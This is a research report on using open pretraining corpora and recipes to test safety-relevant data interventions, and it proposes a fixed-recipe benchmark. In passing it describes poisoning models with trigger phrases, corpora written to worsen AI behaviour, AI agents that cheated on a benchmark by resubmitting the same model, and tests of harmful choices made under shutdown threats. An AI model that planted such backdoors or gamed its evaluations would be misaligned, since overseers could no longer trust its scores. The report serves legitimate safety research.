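| O'Brien and colleagues | DataComp-LM, deduplicated | 6.9 billion; 550 billion | Recipe, number of tokens | Correct answers on the removed subject | At least three runs of each attack | Down to about chance |
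| Li, Chen and colleagues | C4 and 4chan | 1 billion; 20 to 26 billion | Architecture, amount of C4 | Toxicity of continuations after DPO, from 0 to 100 | Two training seeds | 38.9 to 27.5 |

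## How well do these testbeds suit safety-relevant interventions?

A shared testbed removes most of the differences that make attack rates from separate papers hard to compare. The open corpora and recipes already do this for capability research, and much of that benefit carries over to safety research, but their makers designed them to measure capability.

### What researchers can reuse

Anyone can download the DataComp-LM text, so different groups can intervene on the same documents. O'Brien and colleagues removed dual-use biology from it, and Tice and colleagues removed text about AI. *Olmix* (2026), a study of how to set the proportions of a training mix, sorted the DataComp-LM text into 24 topics and trained billion-parameter models on different blends of those topics, each for 100 billion tokens. It evaluated the models on 52 tests of mathematics, code and common sense. Adding disposition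 items to the tests would show whether the balance of topics affects how such models predict an AI will act, and would take very little compute compared with training them.

Published costs let researchers work out which experiments they can afford. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports an experiment in a small artificial world; the researchers judged that a version in ordinary language would take too much compute. They varied the share of one variant of the data in pretraining, then fine-tuned every model towards the other variant. They measured how far misalignment on one task spread to others, relative to the change on the task itself. When the task was hard, a larger share in pretraining raised this ratio from about 0.20 to 0.37, but the share made little difference when the task was easy.

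That may be too pessimistic. Testing five shares with three seeds each would take 3,600 H100 hours at DataComp-LM's 1B-1x scale, or about $6,300 at the hourly price Tice and colleagues' estimates imply. It is less certain that models this small would show the effect clearly in ordinary language.

Released checkpoints further reduce the compute needed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how models pick up a planted behaviour. In some experiments, they resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point, with its optimiser state, instead of pretraining a new model.

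A common recipe also makes safety scores comparable across corpora. *MixtureVitae* (2025) reports attack success rates (lower is better) for models that differ only in their training corpus, each trained on 300 billion tokens with the open-sci-ref recipe.

| Test | MixtureVitae | Comma | Common Corpus (English) | Nemotron-CC (high quality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 8.1% | 9.0% | 12.8% | 10.2% |
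| Do-Not-Answer | 28.2% | 24.7% | 21.6% | 21.0% |
| AdvBench | 86.9% | 92.1% | 70.6% | 85.8% |

The 21.5-point spread on AdvBench suggests that the choice of corpus can matter a good deal, although the table gives only one figure per corpus. But Common Corpus, the safest on AdvBench, is the least safe on ToxiGen. Using the same recipe for every corpus makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't settle which test deserves attention.

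### Does safety text cost capability?

Li and colleagues chose the contents of DCLM-Baseline by keeping whatever raised test scores, so almost any added document is likely to help those scores less than the average page already there. Tice and colleagues suggest this may be why their aligned documents lowered average capability by 2 to 4 points.

Their published scores allow a rough check. They say DataComp-LM used four of their seven tests (MMLU, ARC-Easy, GSM8K and PIQA) to tune its corpus. The other three test following instructions, recalling facts and handling individual characters in words. The table gives the average drop in score compared with the unfiltered model, in percentage points.

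| When the model read the aligned documents | Four tuned tests | Three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout training | 7.3 | 1.0 |
| Midtraining only | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Last billion tokens | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The losses are mainly on the tuned tests, as expected if the explanation is correct. This is only weak evidence, because the fact-recall test started at 11 per cent and had little room to fall.

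Dilution is unlikely to explain most of the loss in the model trained on the documents throughout. When Li and colleagues replaced a third of DCLM-Baseline with books, code and similar sources, their Core score fell by 1.2 points. If the drop is proportional to the amount of new text, replacing 1 per cent would lower the score by about 0.04 points. The loss Tice and colleagues measured is about a hundred times larger. Their average and Core use different scales, but that can't account for so large a gap.

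Variation between runs is a more likely explanation, especially since the losses on ARC-Easy and PIQA did not recur on the filtered corpus. PIQA has two options per question, so that model's 55 per cent is close to chance. The low score may be due to the format rather than the everyday physics being tested. Dilution is more plausible for the model trained on the documents last, because they made up half of its final billion tokens.

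Adding text to a corpus tuned for capability doesn't always reduce capability. Sam and colleagues took their web pages from FineWeb-Edu, whose developers used capability tests to set its filter. Models that started on safety text earlier were slightly more capable, which Sam and colleagues attribute to the quality of their synthetic text.

To separate the cost of safety data from the cost of adding anything at all, an experiment needs three arms:

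1. The unmodified corpus.
2. The corpus plus filler documents. The same language models write these in the same genres and lengths, but about something unrelated, such as disputes over railway timetables.
3. The corpus plus the safety documents.

Suppose the arms score 49, 46 and 45. Adding synthetic text of any kind then lowers the score by three points, and the safety content lowers it by one more. With several seeds per arm, the researchers could also tell whether a one-point difference is more than noise.

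Repeating the experiment on a less tuned corpus, such as RefinedWeb, would test the explanation. The extra sources lowered DCLM-Baseline's score but raised RefinedWeb's by 1.4 points. If the filler lowers scores on DCLM-Baseline but not on RefinedWeb, tuning is probably responsible. Researchers should also report results on capability tests that the corpus builders never used.

Lu and colleagues came close to this design with their final windows of training text. They gave every branch the same number of tokens and included two kinds of ordinary web text as controls. The safety branch scored about 0.9 points below the main web branch on four capability tests, a much smaller drop than Tice and colleagues measured.

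The training data for the control branch built on prose about how AI ought to behave contained more examples of explicit refusal than the safety branch's data, but that control kept less of its refusal behaviour after DPO. Copying refusals therefore probably doesn't explain the safety branch's advantage.

### Do small models rank interventions correctly?

DataComp-LM saves money by using small models to predict how well curation methods will work at larger scales. It tested ten methods and found that capability scores at small scales track those at 7 billion parameters. Nobody has published a comparable check for dispositions.

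Suppose a group has ten ideas for changing the training text. Testing all ten at 7B-1x takes 37,000 H100 hours, while testing them at 1B-1x and then testing the best two at 7B-1x takes 9,800. How well the second plan works depends on the correlation r between an intervention's effect in small models and its effect in large ones. By the formula used earlier for the best of ten corpora, the intervention that does best at 1B-1x should be, on average, 1.54r standard deviations above the mean at 7B-1x, which is 1.46 when r is 0.95 and 0.46 when r is 0.3. Choosing at random would work as well when r is zero and better when r is negative.

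Results from a small model could make an intervention look worse or better than it would be in a larger one. A small model might be unable to apply a general principle to a new situation, so an intervention that teaches principles would look useless and the group would drop it. A small model might also improve by matching phrases in the question to phrases in the added documents, while a larger model might not.

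The little evidence that exists is mixed:

- Biderman and colleagues found that changing pronouns late in training reduced gender stereotyping at every model size they tested, as measured by a benchmark called WinoBias. Scores on a second benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, jumped around so much that they couldn't say whether the bias was changing or the benchmark was unreliable.
- Minder and colleagues got almost nothing on AIRiskDilemmas from first-person comments at 1.7 billion parameters and 18 points at 3 billion, though the larger models also read five times as much text.
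- Larger models seem more prone to emergent misalignment during fine-tuning. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) cites earlier work to this effect and reports a similar trend, with smaller versions of its fine-tuned models giving themselves lower scores for harmfulness.

The pronoun result supports transfer, but the change was simple and the test closely matched it. The other two results suggest that a disposition can change with model size even when the intervention stays the same. A null result from a small model should therefore be treated as weak evidence, at least when the intervention is meant to teach something general.

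### Share or absolute count?

An experimenter who moves between scales also has to choose whether to keep the added text constant as a share of the training data or as a number of tokens. One per cent of the training data is 82 million tokens at 400M-1x and 1.38 billion at 7B-1x, or about 110,000 and 1.9 million documents at the average length of Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents (about 740 tokens). If the number is kept constant instead, the 5 billion tokens they added in pretraining would fill 61 per cent of the smallest run. Either the number or the share has to change about 17-fold between these two scales, so an effect that grows or shrinks with scale may have nothing to do with model size.

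For some behaviours, there is good evidence that the number of documents that teach them matters. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to behave abnormally after a trigger phrase. A near-constant number of documents was enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The study used three seeds for each setting, and at two of the sizes it also halved and doubled the ordinary text to separate the effect of the amount of training from that of model size.

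Lu and colleagues' results suggest that safety text's share of the training data matters, not just its token count. The same window of safety text protected refusal less when more training came before it. Shrinking the window to 5 million tokens at the earliest checkpoint almost eliminated the effect, but that changed both count and share. Longer training could also have made the later checkpoints harder to change, whatever the share.

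These findings may fit together because a trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the corpus, so the model rarely learns anything different about it from ordinary text. When the added text is about honest AI systems, the model also learns from everything else the corpus contains about AI. If so, the effect of added documents depends on their share of the text on the same subject. Tice and colleagues' blocklist flagged 46.5 billion of 500 billion tokens, so their synthetic documents made up about a tenth of the text about AI, and probably more because the blocklist also flagged many unrelated pages.

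Placement also matters. Half a billion tokens at the end of training worked about as well as 5.5 billion spread throughout, so neither the overall share nor the number of tokens fully explains the effect. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed quantity of documents would be enough for larger models.

An experimenter could test whether the effect depends on the number of safety documents or on their share of the training text by doubling the text while keeping model size fixed. One arm would keep the original number of safety documents, and another would have twice as many. The number matters if the original effect persists in the first arm, and the share matters if it persists only in the second. DataComp-LM already has two 7B scales, one with twice the training text of the other, but each run at the larger scale takes 7,300 H100 hours.

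### The recipe stops before the assistant

DataComp-LM's recipe produces a base model, and its tests suit base models. Most safety questions are about the assistants that developers build from base models. Groups that study assistants add their own post-training, so their results on assistants are no longer comparable with each other.

Post-training can also bring out differences that earlier tests miss. Lu and colleagues' branches looked alike after supervised fine-tuning and differed only after DPO or reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a Model Spec, a developer's statement of how its model should behave. Two models given the same alignment fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which Model Spec the documents discussed.

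It can hide differences too. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the documents from Tice and colleagues on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After pretraining, one arm was trained on 230,000 aligned documents, about 340 million tokens. A second was trained on the same number of misaligned documents, and a third skipped this step. All three then received fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for reasoning about mathematics and code, with no safety training.

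On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps than in the original study. On seven tests of conversation, the aligned and misaligned models did about equally well on five, and each did better on one of the other two. Both did at least as well as the model trained without extra documents, perhaps because any text about alignment makes the subject more salient to a model. On tests where the model acts as an agent, the average scores did not differ significantly.

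This is a serious warning about relying on questions that resemble the training documents. It is weaker evidence against alignment pretraining, because the model was trained on the documents only after pretraining. OpenAI also suggests that 340 million tokens may be too few. The model, the amount of text and the post-training all differed from those in the original study, so nobody can tell which difference shrank the effect.

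A standard post-training stage would make such comparisons easier, and it need not take much compute. Tice and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning covered about 4 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of what their models had already been trained on. At 1B-1x, the same fine-tuning would equal about 14 per cent of the pretraining tokens, still far less than a second pretraining run.

### An old pool and a newer web

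Because DCLM-Pool ends in 2022, removing its text about AI mainly tests the influence of fiction, forecasts and academic arguments. A developer in 2026 would also remove years of product reviews, chat transcripts and news about assistants that misbehaved, so the effect could be larger, smaller or reversed.

The age of the pool also affects dose. Suppose that text about AI now makes up twice the share that Tice and colleagues' blocklist flagged. Synthetic documents equal to 1 per cent of the corpus would then be about a twentieth of the text on the subject instead of a tenth. If competition with other text about AI limits the effect, a developer would need about twice as many synthetic documents for the same effect. The doubling is hypothetical, but running the same blocklist over FineWeb's snapshots year by year would measure the actual change without training any models.

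An old pool is better for some purposes. It contains few AI assistants' answers, so a researcher can add them in known amounts and compare the resulting model with one trained on almost none, which isn't possible with a recent crawl.

### Which interventions fit

The ratings below assume that the researcher adds disposition tests, since the standard suites have almost none.

| Intervention | Fit | Main reason |
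|---|---|---|
| Removing a narrow technical subject | Well | The outcome is knowledge, which ordinary tests can measure in a base model |
| Changing the balance of topics | Well | The corpus is already sorted by topic and the total amount of text stays constant |
| Adding or removing toxic text | Partly | Base models show the change in tone, but the benefits claimed for toxic text appear after further training or steering |
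| Rewriting harmful pages | Partly | The recipe fits, but testing refusal requires post-training |
| Removing text about AI | Partly | The pool has little text about modern assistants |
| Adding documents about AI behaviour | Partly | Dose, added-text effects and model size can each distort the result |
| Changing the order of the text | Badly in DataComp-LM, well in OLMo 2 and Pythia | DataComp-LM requires shuffling, while the model suites allow branching from a checkpoint |
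| Studying recent text about assistants | Badly in DCLM-Pool, partly in FineWeb | FineWeb has newer crawls, but much else on the web changed in the same years |
| Changing how a model acts over long tasks with tools | Badly | Models of up to 7 billion parameters trained this way can't manage such tasks |

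## How could a fixed-recipe benchmark for safety-relevant data be designed?

As of October 2026, no published benchmark appears to fix the recipe and then score training data by the dispositions of the resulting model. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that improve language models, lists the existing data-curation benchmarks, including DataPerf, the DataComp series, Curation-Bench and several newer ones in which an agent prepares data or post-trains a model. It doesn't describe any of them as testing dispositions.

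Two projects come close to a fixed-recipe benchmark for safety-relevant data. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) pairs 17 models with 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure, but its entrants don't build data. They estimate the probability that fine-tuning a model on a dataset will significantly increase a failure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop post-training methods that reduce failures such as deception without much loss of capability. Their scoring rule is the closest published example for a data benchmark to follow, but the agents could change the training method as well as the data, and they worked on finished assistants.

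The design below is therefore a proposal. It keeps the structure of DataComp-LM and takes most of its other parts from published experiments.

### The pool and three tracks

DCLM-Pool ends in 2022, so FineWeb's snapshots are a better source. The organisers could divide them into two equal blocks, one from before ChatGPT's release and one from 2023 onwards. Each page would keep its URL and crawl date and carry labels for its genre, whether it promotes or merely discusses a harm, and how it portrays AI. The organisers should remove dual-use biology before releasing the data, because the labels would make it easy to find.

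Labelling on this scale is feasible. The FineWeb-Edu classifier took 6,000 H100 hours to label 15 trillion tokens. At the same rate, the 7.85 trillion tokens that Li and colleagues provide for 7B-1x would take about 3,100 hours. Once the organisers have that classifier's embeddings, they only have to fit another regression to them for each further label.

Entrants would compete in three tracks, each with its own control.

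| Track | What entrants may do | Limit, as a share of training tokens | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Remove pages and replace them from the pool | 10% | Random removal of as much text in the same genres |
| Adding | Write new documents | 1% | Neutral documents of the same number, length and style |
| Rewriting | Rewrite pages from the pool | 5% | Plain paraphrases of the same pages |

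The limits on filtering and adding data are close to those Tice and colleagues used. The pool holds dozens of times more data than one training run uses, so an entrant who removes pages can replace them with new ones instead of repeating pages already in the training set.

Northen and Wang (2026), in *Teach reality, not ethics*, show how closely a control can match an intervention. They continued training several open models on documents about how people, ecosystems and AI depend on one another, then tested whether the models, under pressure, would approve the destruction of ecosystems. Their control corpus has the same number of documents, with the same length, style and structure of reasoning, but contains no living things. Its documents weigh losses of capital or reliability but never of jobs or health, because harm to people would reintroduce part of the content being tested. They trained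 only one model, a smaller one, on the control corpus, and its decisions did not improve. This supports their view that the content mattered, though they used a single seed.

The adding track needs a second control, because OpenAI's results suggest that any text about AI alignment might improve behaviour. One control should use neutral documents about unrelated subjects, and the other should use neutral documents about AI, such as articles on how weather services use it.

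Two further rules would keep entries comparable. The same named open-weight model would write all the synthetic text, including the controls, so that no entry could win because a better model wrote its text. Entrants would also have to link every rewritten page to its source, as Northen and Wang do for the research papers behind their documents. Organisers could then check whether a rewrite adds claims to the original.

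### Two scales and a frozen post-training stage

The benchmark would use 1B-1x for most entries and 7B-1x for the most promising. Testing only at 1B-1x would be risky, because an entry that fails there may still work in a larger model. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that documents about how an AI should act changed the behaviour of models with 12 billion or more parameters, but had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model at any dose up to 50 million tokens. The 400M-1x scale needs less compute, but its models would probably misread too many questions.

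Every model would go through the same stages:

1. Pretraining with DataComp-LM's settings, plus a small share of general-knowledge multiple-choice questions that teach the answer format.
2. Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of ordinary conversations.
3. DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs.
4. A wear test, which fine-tunes the model briefly on data that conflicts with the behaviour the entrant wanted.

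The organisers would test capability and disposition after each training stage. Testing only the base model would miss differences like the one Lu and colleagues saw only after DPO.

The wear test comes from Baines and colleagues. They built a fictional setting in which a model chooses ships for trade routes. Before fine-tuning, they trained one model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13 per cent.

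Those documents would have scored very well on a benchmark with only clean post-training. But developers can't be sure that their own fine-tuning data contain no conflicting examples, so a score from before the wear test is weak evidence of how much of the documents' effect would survive in practice. The wear test is easy to run because it needs only a few thousand examples.

Including safety examples in the fine-tuning stage can hide the effect of the pretraining text, but leaving them out, as OpenAI did, produces an assistant that no developer would release. The organisers could run both versions. Fine-tuning a 1B model on 100,000 conversations, the number Lu and colleagues used, would take under an hour on one H100 if the conversations are about as long as those of Tice and colleagues.

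No single recipe can represent all post-training. With another model, Baines and colleagues found that charter documents made a 34 per cent difference after supervised fine-tuning but only 8 per cent after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Geodesic Research, the group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, now writes that the method is not "a one-size-fits-all solution" when production post-training follows. The benchmark's results would hold for its own frozen post-training stage, and the organisers should number each version of it so that nobody compares scores across versions.

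Capability tests also have to suit the scale, so at 1B-1x the benchmark should use Core and a version of MMLU in which the model completes the answer. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026), an account of a competition on testing models early in training, reports no meaningful signal from the multiple-choice version for models of 500 million to 3 billion parameters.

### The scoring rule

Under the proposed rule, an entry's disposition score counts only if its loss of capability stays within a stated bound. The organisers should measure that loss against the unmodified corpus, because a developer who adopts the entry takes on the total loss. They should measure the entry's gain in disposition against the matched controls, which isolate the effect of its content.

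A gate of this kind can easily be too lenient. Chen and colleagues disqualify a method if the 95 per cent confidence interval of its score on any of three capability tests falls entirely below that of the original model. Their version of MMLU has 300 questions. At an accuracy near one half, each interval extends

1.96 × √(0.25/300) = 5.7 points

either side of the score, so the two intervals separate only after a drop of about 11 points. Chen and colleagues are open about this. Scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell for the best method on all ten failures they studied, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, and every one of those methods passed.

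Under such a gate, a noisier test is easier to pass. The proposed benchmark should reverse this by requiring an entrant to show that the loss is small. An entry passes if

L + t × s × √(2/n) ≤ δ.

L is the measured loss, s is the standard deviation between seeds, n is the number of seeds per arm, t is a constant from statistical tables that allows for the small number of seeds, and δ is the bound. The three Core scores that Li and colleagues report for DCLM-Baseline at 1B-1x suggest an s of about 0.75 points. With a bound of 2 points and 95 per cent confidence, the largest measured loss allowed would then be 1.1 points with five seeds per arm and 0.7 with three. This rightly encourages entrants to run more seeds.

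The average can hide a large loss on one or two tests, as it did in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. A second, looser bound on each test would catch such a loss.

Instead of a gate, the benchmark could use a single weighted score or publish a trade-off curve. Among the five models below, all from Tice and colleagues, the winner depends on which rule is used. Capability is the average over seven tests. Aligned choices are measured on the Article questions after post-training, with the prompt that calls the assistant helpful, honest and harmless.

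| Model | Capability | Aligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 49 | 66 |
| Filtered | 48 | 72 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 45 | 91 |
| Aligned documents in midtraining | 47 | 86 |
| Aligned documents in the last billion tokens | 47 | 91 |

If the scores are taken at face value, the last model wins with a bound of 2 points and the filtered model wins with a bound of 1 point. The bound is a judgement about how much capability a developer will give up, and the organisers should publish it before anyone enters.

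A weighted score adds w times capability to the share of aligned choices. The last model wins when w is below 12.5, and the unfiltered model wins when it is above. The filtered model does not win at any weight, although it is the right choice for a developer who can accept losing exactly one point of capability. A weighted score can also favor an entry despite a severe loss of capability. At w = 1, an entry that lost 20 points of capability and gained 25 points of aligned choices would beat the unmodified corpus.

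A trade-off curve shows every entry that no other entry beats on both measures. Here those are the unfiltered model, the filtered model and the one with documents in the last billion tokens. The curve keeps both scores visible and requires no weighting between them, but it doesn't produce a single winner, and noisy scores can put an entry on it by luck. It is probably best to rank entries by the gate and publish the whole curve beside the ranking. Strictly, none of these models could pass the gate, because one run per arm can't show that a loss is small.

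The benchmark also has to combine several dispositions. For each test, Chen and colleagues compute the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves,

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

and take the geometric mean over the tests. A method that fails to improve even one test therefore scores zero. This stops an entrant from buying honesty with sycophancy, but it magnifies noise. An entry with shares of 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.01 gets 0.22, and if the last share were 0.05 it would get 0.32. For pretraining arms, whose effects are often close to zero, an ordinary average would be steadier. A separate rule could reject any entry that clearly worsens one disposition, as Chen and colleagues do when they tackle all ten failures together.

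One of the tests should consist of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Without it, a corpus that makes a model refuse nearly everything would score well.

### Entrants who write to the test

Entrants who know the test questions can write documents that answer them. They may do this without intending to cheat, because an entrant who wants models to report failed backups will naturally write about failed backups. But the score would then measure how well the documents match the test.

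Hidden questions are the basic safeguard, and they should differ from the published ones more than the held-out set of Tice and colleagues did. The benchmark could have twelve topics, such as deceiving an evaluator or hiding a mistake, and publish sample questions for six of them. Different people and models would write the hidden questions, which would cover all twelve. Each entry would get three scores:

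- A gain on the published questions alone would suggest that the model has memorised them.
- A gain on hidden questions about the six published topics would show that it has learned how an AI acts in those situations.
- A gain on the six hidden topics would be evidence of something more general.

The third gain will usually be the smallest. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of five of their charter's seven rules and left out the other two. Training on documents about the whole charter beforehand raised compliance with the two omitted rules from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in Gemma 3 27B. These gains shrank when the documents described the two rules without showing a model obeying them.

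An entrant can get around hidden topics by writing about every conceivable situation. The organisers can't forbid this, since a developer might sensibly do the same, but they can have a language model search the entry's documents for scenarios like each hidden question and report separate scores for questions with and without a close match. Curation-Bench's leak check wouldn't be enough, because it only detects shared wording and a scenario can reappear in different words.

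A second test format guards against entries that work only on two-option questions. Northen and Wang used two formats. In the first, the model picked from a fixed list of options as the pressure rose over six levels, from a neutral request to a threat of shutdown and beyond. In the second, it divided a quota between a harmful source and a harmless one, without a list of options. The first format is scored from 0 to 1, and lower scores are better in both.

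| Model | Fixed options, before and after | Harmful allocations out of 300, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.418, 0.373 | 52, 6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.250, 0.004 | 109, 85 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.545, 0.236 | 70, 0 |

The fixed options alone suggest that the documents hardly affected Phi-4 and nearly eliminated harmful behavior in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but the allocations suggest the reverse. The test also needs to include pressure. Before training, the Llama model made no harmful allocations at the four lowest pressure levels and 70 out of 100 at the two highest, so a test without pressure would have shown no harmful behavior to reduce.

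The second format should record what a model does rather than its stated values. After the 164 conflicting examples, the charter-trained model from Baines and colleagues still knew and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, but it mostly chose profit in its work. For the failed backup, the model could write the morning log itself, and a judge could check whether the log mentions the failure. In one of Northen and Wang's tests, the model reviews development proposals that never name the ecological harm, which makes it harder to pass by recognising the approved answer. The backup scenario could similarly leave out the word "mistake".

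*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) goes further by using conflicting instructions, simulated tools and conversations that escalate over several turns. It tested 24 frontier models, and those that did well in one category tended to do well in others. That pattern may not hold between two models whose training text differs by 1 per cent. Among OpenAI's three models, the one trained on aligned documents did best on a test of log falsification but worst on a test of checking long documents.

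Models at the benchmark's scales can't manage long tasks with tools, but a 7B model could hold a conversation. Chen and colleagues tested assistants of 2 to 7 billion parameters with Petri, a program in which one language model invents a scenario and questions another over several turns. The scenarios are new each time, so an entrant can't copy them. The assistants in that study had far more training than a 7B-1x model, so the organisers would first have to check that their own models can follow such a conversation.

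Luck is harder to exclude than copying. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a better score, and this was the only form of cheating that got a method into the top three. If the organisers retrain the leading entries with new seeds, a lucky run gives no advantage. They should also limit each team to one scored entry per round, replace some hidden questions between rounds, and ask for a log of earlier attempts, as Kang and colleagues do.

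### When an entry makes behaviour worse

Some entries will make models less honest or more hostile. A filter might do this by accident, but a set of documents could be designed to do it, and publishing that set would give others a tested way to produce a badly behaved model.

Tice and colleagues faced this problem and released their misaligned documents. They argue that these documents did only modest harm compared with the benefit of aligned documents, and that anyone who wants a misaligned model has simpler ways to make one. The second argument is stronger, since a small amount of fine-tuning on bad advice is enough. The first holds only for documents spread throughout training, since those added late did much more harm. The release was also useful because it let OpenAI train its own comparison model on the same documents.

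A reasonable policy would treat filters and documents differently. The organisers should publish every filter with its score, including those that worsen behaviour, because a developer may already be using a similar one and wouldn't find out from a leaderboard that listed only successes. The organisers should refuse documents written to worsen behaviour. To check that the tests can detect worse behaviour, they can use the documents that Tice and colleagues have already released. If other submitted documents turn out to worsen behaviour, the organisers could publish the score and a description of the method, and give researchers the text on request.

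Withholding the text gives limited protection, because the same pipeline can usually write both aligned and misaligned documents. Someone with a good recipe for aligned documents therefore has most of what they need to produce misaligned ones. Withholding text also makes entries harder to reproduce, and DataComp-LM's rules are meant to ensure that entries are reproducible.

Anything the organisers put on an open web page may end up in the next crawl. Future models would then train on the test questions and on thousands of stories about deceitful machines. Northen and Wang withhold nearly all their scenarios for this reason. The organisers should distribute documents in encrypted archives and put a fixed, unusual string of characters in each one, so that corpus builders can find and remove any that are crawled anyway.

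### What the experiments would cost

One round in the adding track could compare five arms: the unmodified corpus, neutral documents on unrelated subjects, neutral documents about AI, and two entries. The training costs are based on the H100 hours that Li and colleagues give for each scale. Each model would be fine-tuned on 4 billion tokens, as in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. The dollar figures use the hourly price their estimates imply and exclude DPO and testing.

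| Design | Pretraining, in H100 hours | Fine-tuning | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B-1x, five seeds per arm | 25 × 240 = 6,000 | 830 | $12,000 |
| 7B-1x, three seeds per arm | 15 × 3,700 = 55,500 | 1,600 | $100,000 |
| 7B-1x, branching for the last 10% | 3,330 + 15 × 370 = 8,880 | 1,600 | $18,000 |

In the third design, the organisers train one model for 90 per cent of the run and then continue it 15 times, with three seeds for each arm. If they also finish the shared run, pretraining takes a total of 9,250 hours.

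The 1B-1x design is the best of the three at separating an effect from chance. If the share of honest choices varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, the margin of error for the difference between two arms would be about 4.4 points with five seeds and 6.8 with three. The 3-point figure is invented because nobody has published a real one for models like these. The control arms would provide the first real estimate, which would be useful even if no entry succeeded. But a positive result at this scale might not carry over to 7B, and a null result could just mean that the model was too small.

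Pretraining 15 models at 7B-1x gives the strongest evidence about text present throughout training, and only this design can test a filter properly at that size. It uses 20 tokens per parameter, so it can't show whether a difference would persist in a model trained for much longer. It also takes more than nine times as many hours of pretraining as the 1B-1x design, and with three seeds it would still miss a real difference of a few points.

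Branching saves 84 per cent of the pretraining hours and suits tests of documents that a developer would add late in training, but it can't answer some questions. For example, it can't show what happens when a model never reads about AI, because the shared run already includes text about AI. All 15 models also share the same early training, so they probably differ less than models trained from scratch would.

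The organisers could reduce this last problem by training three shared runs and continuing each one five times, once per arm. Pretraining would then take

3 × 3,330 + 15 × 370 = 15,540 hours,

which is still only 28 per cent of the cost of 15 separate runs. Together with the 1B-1x design it comes to about 21,500 hours, slightly more than a single run by Tice and colleagues.

Branching also complicates the dose. The last tenth of a 7B-1x run contains 13.8 billion tokens. If entrants add 1 per cent of the whole run, their documents make up a tenth of that stage. If they add 1 per cent of the stage, the model trains on only 138 million tokens of them. Under a cosine schedule, a common choice, the learning rate has already dropped to about 4 per cent of its peak when the branches begin, so new text changes the model very little. A schedule that holds the rate steady until the branching point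 would test late documents more fairly, but the organisers would have to use it for the full 7B runs as well.
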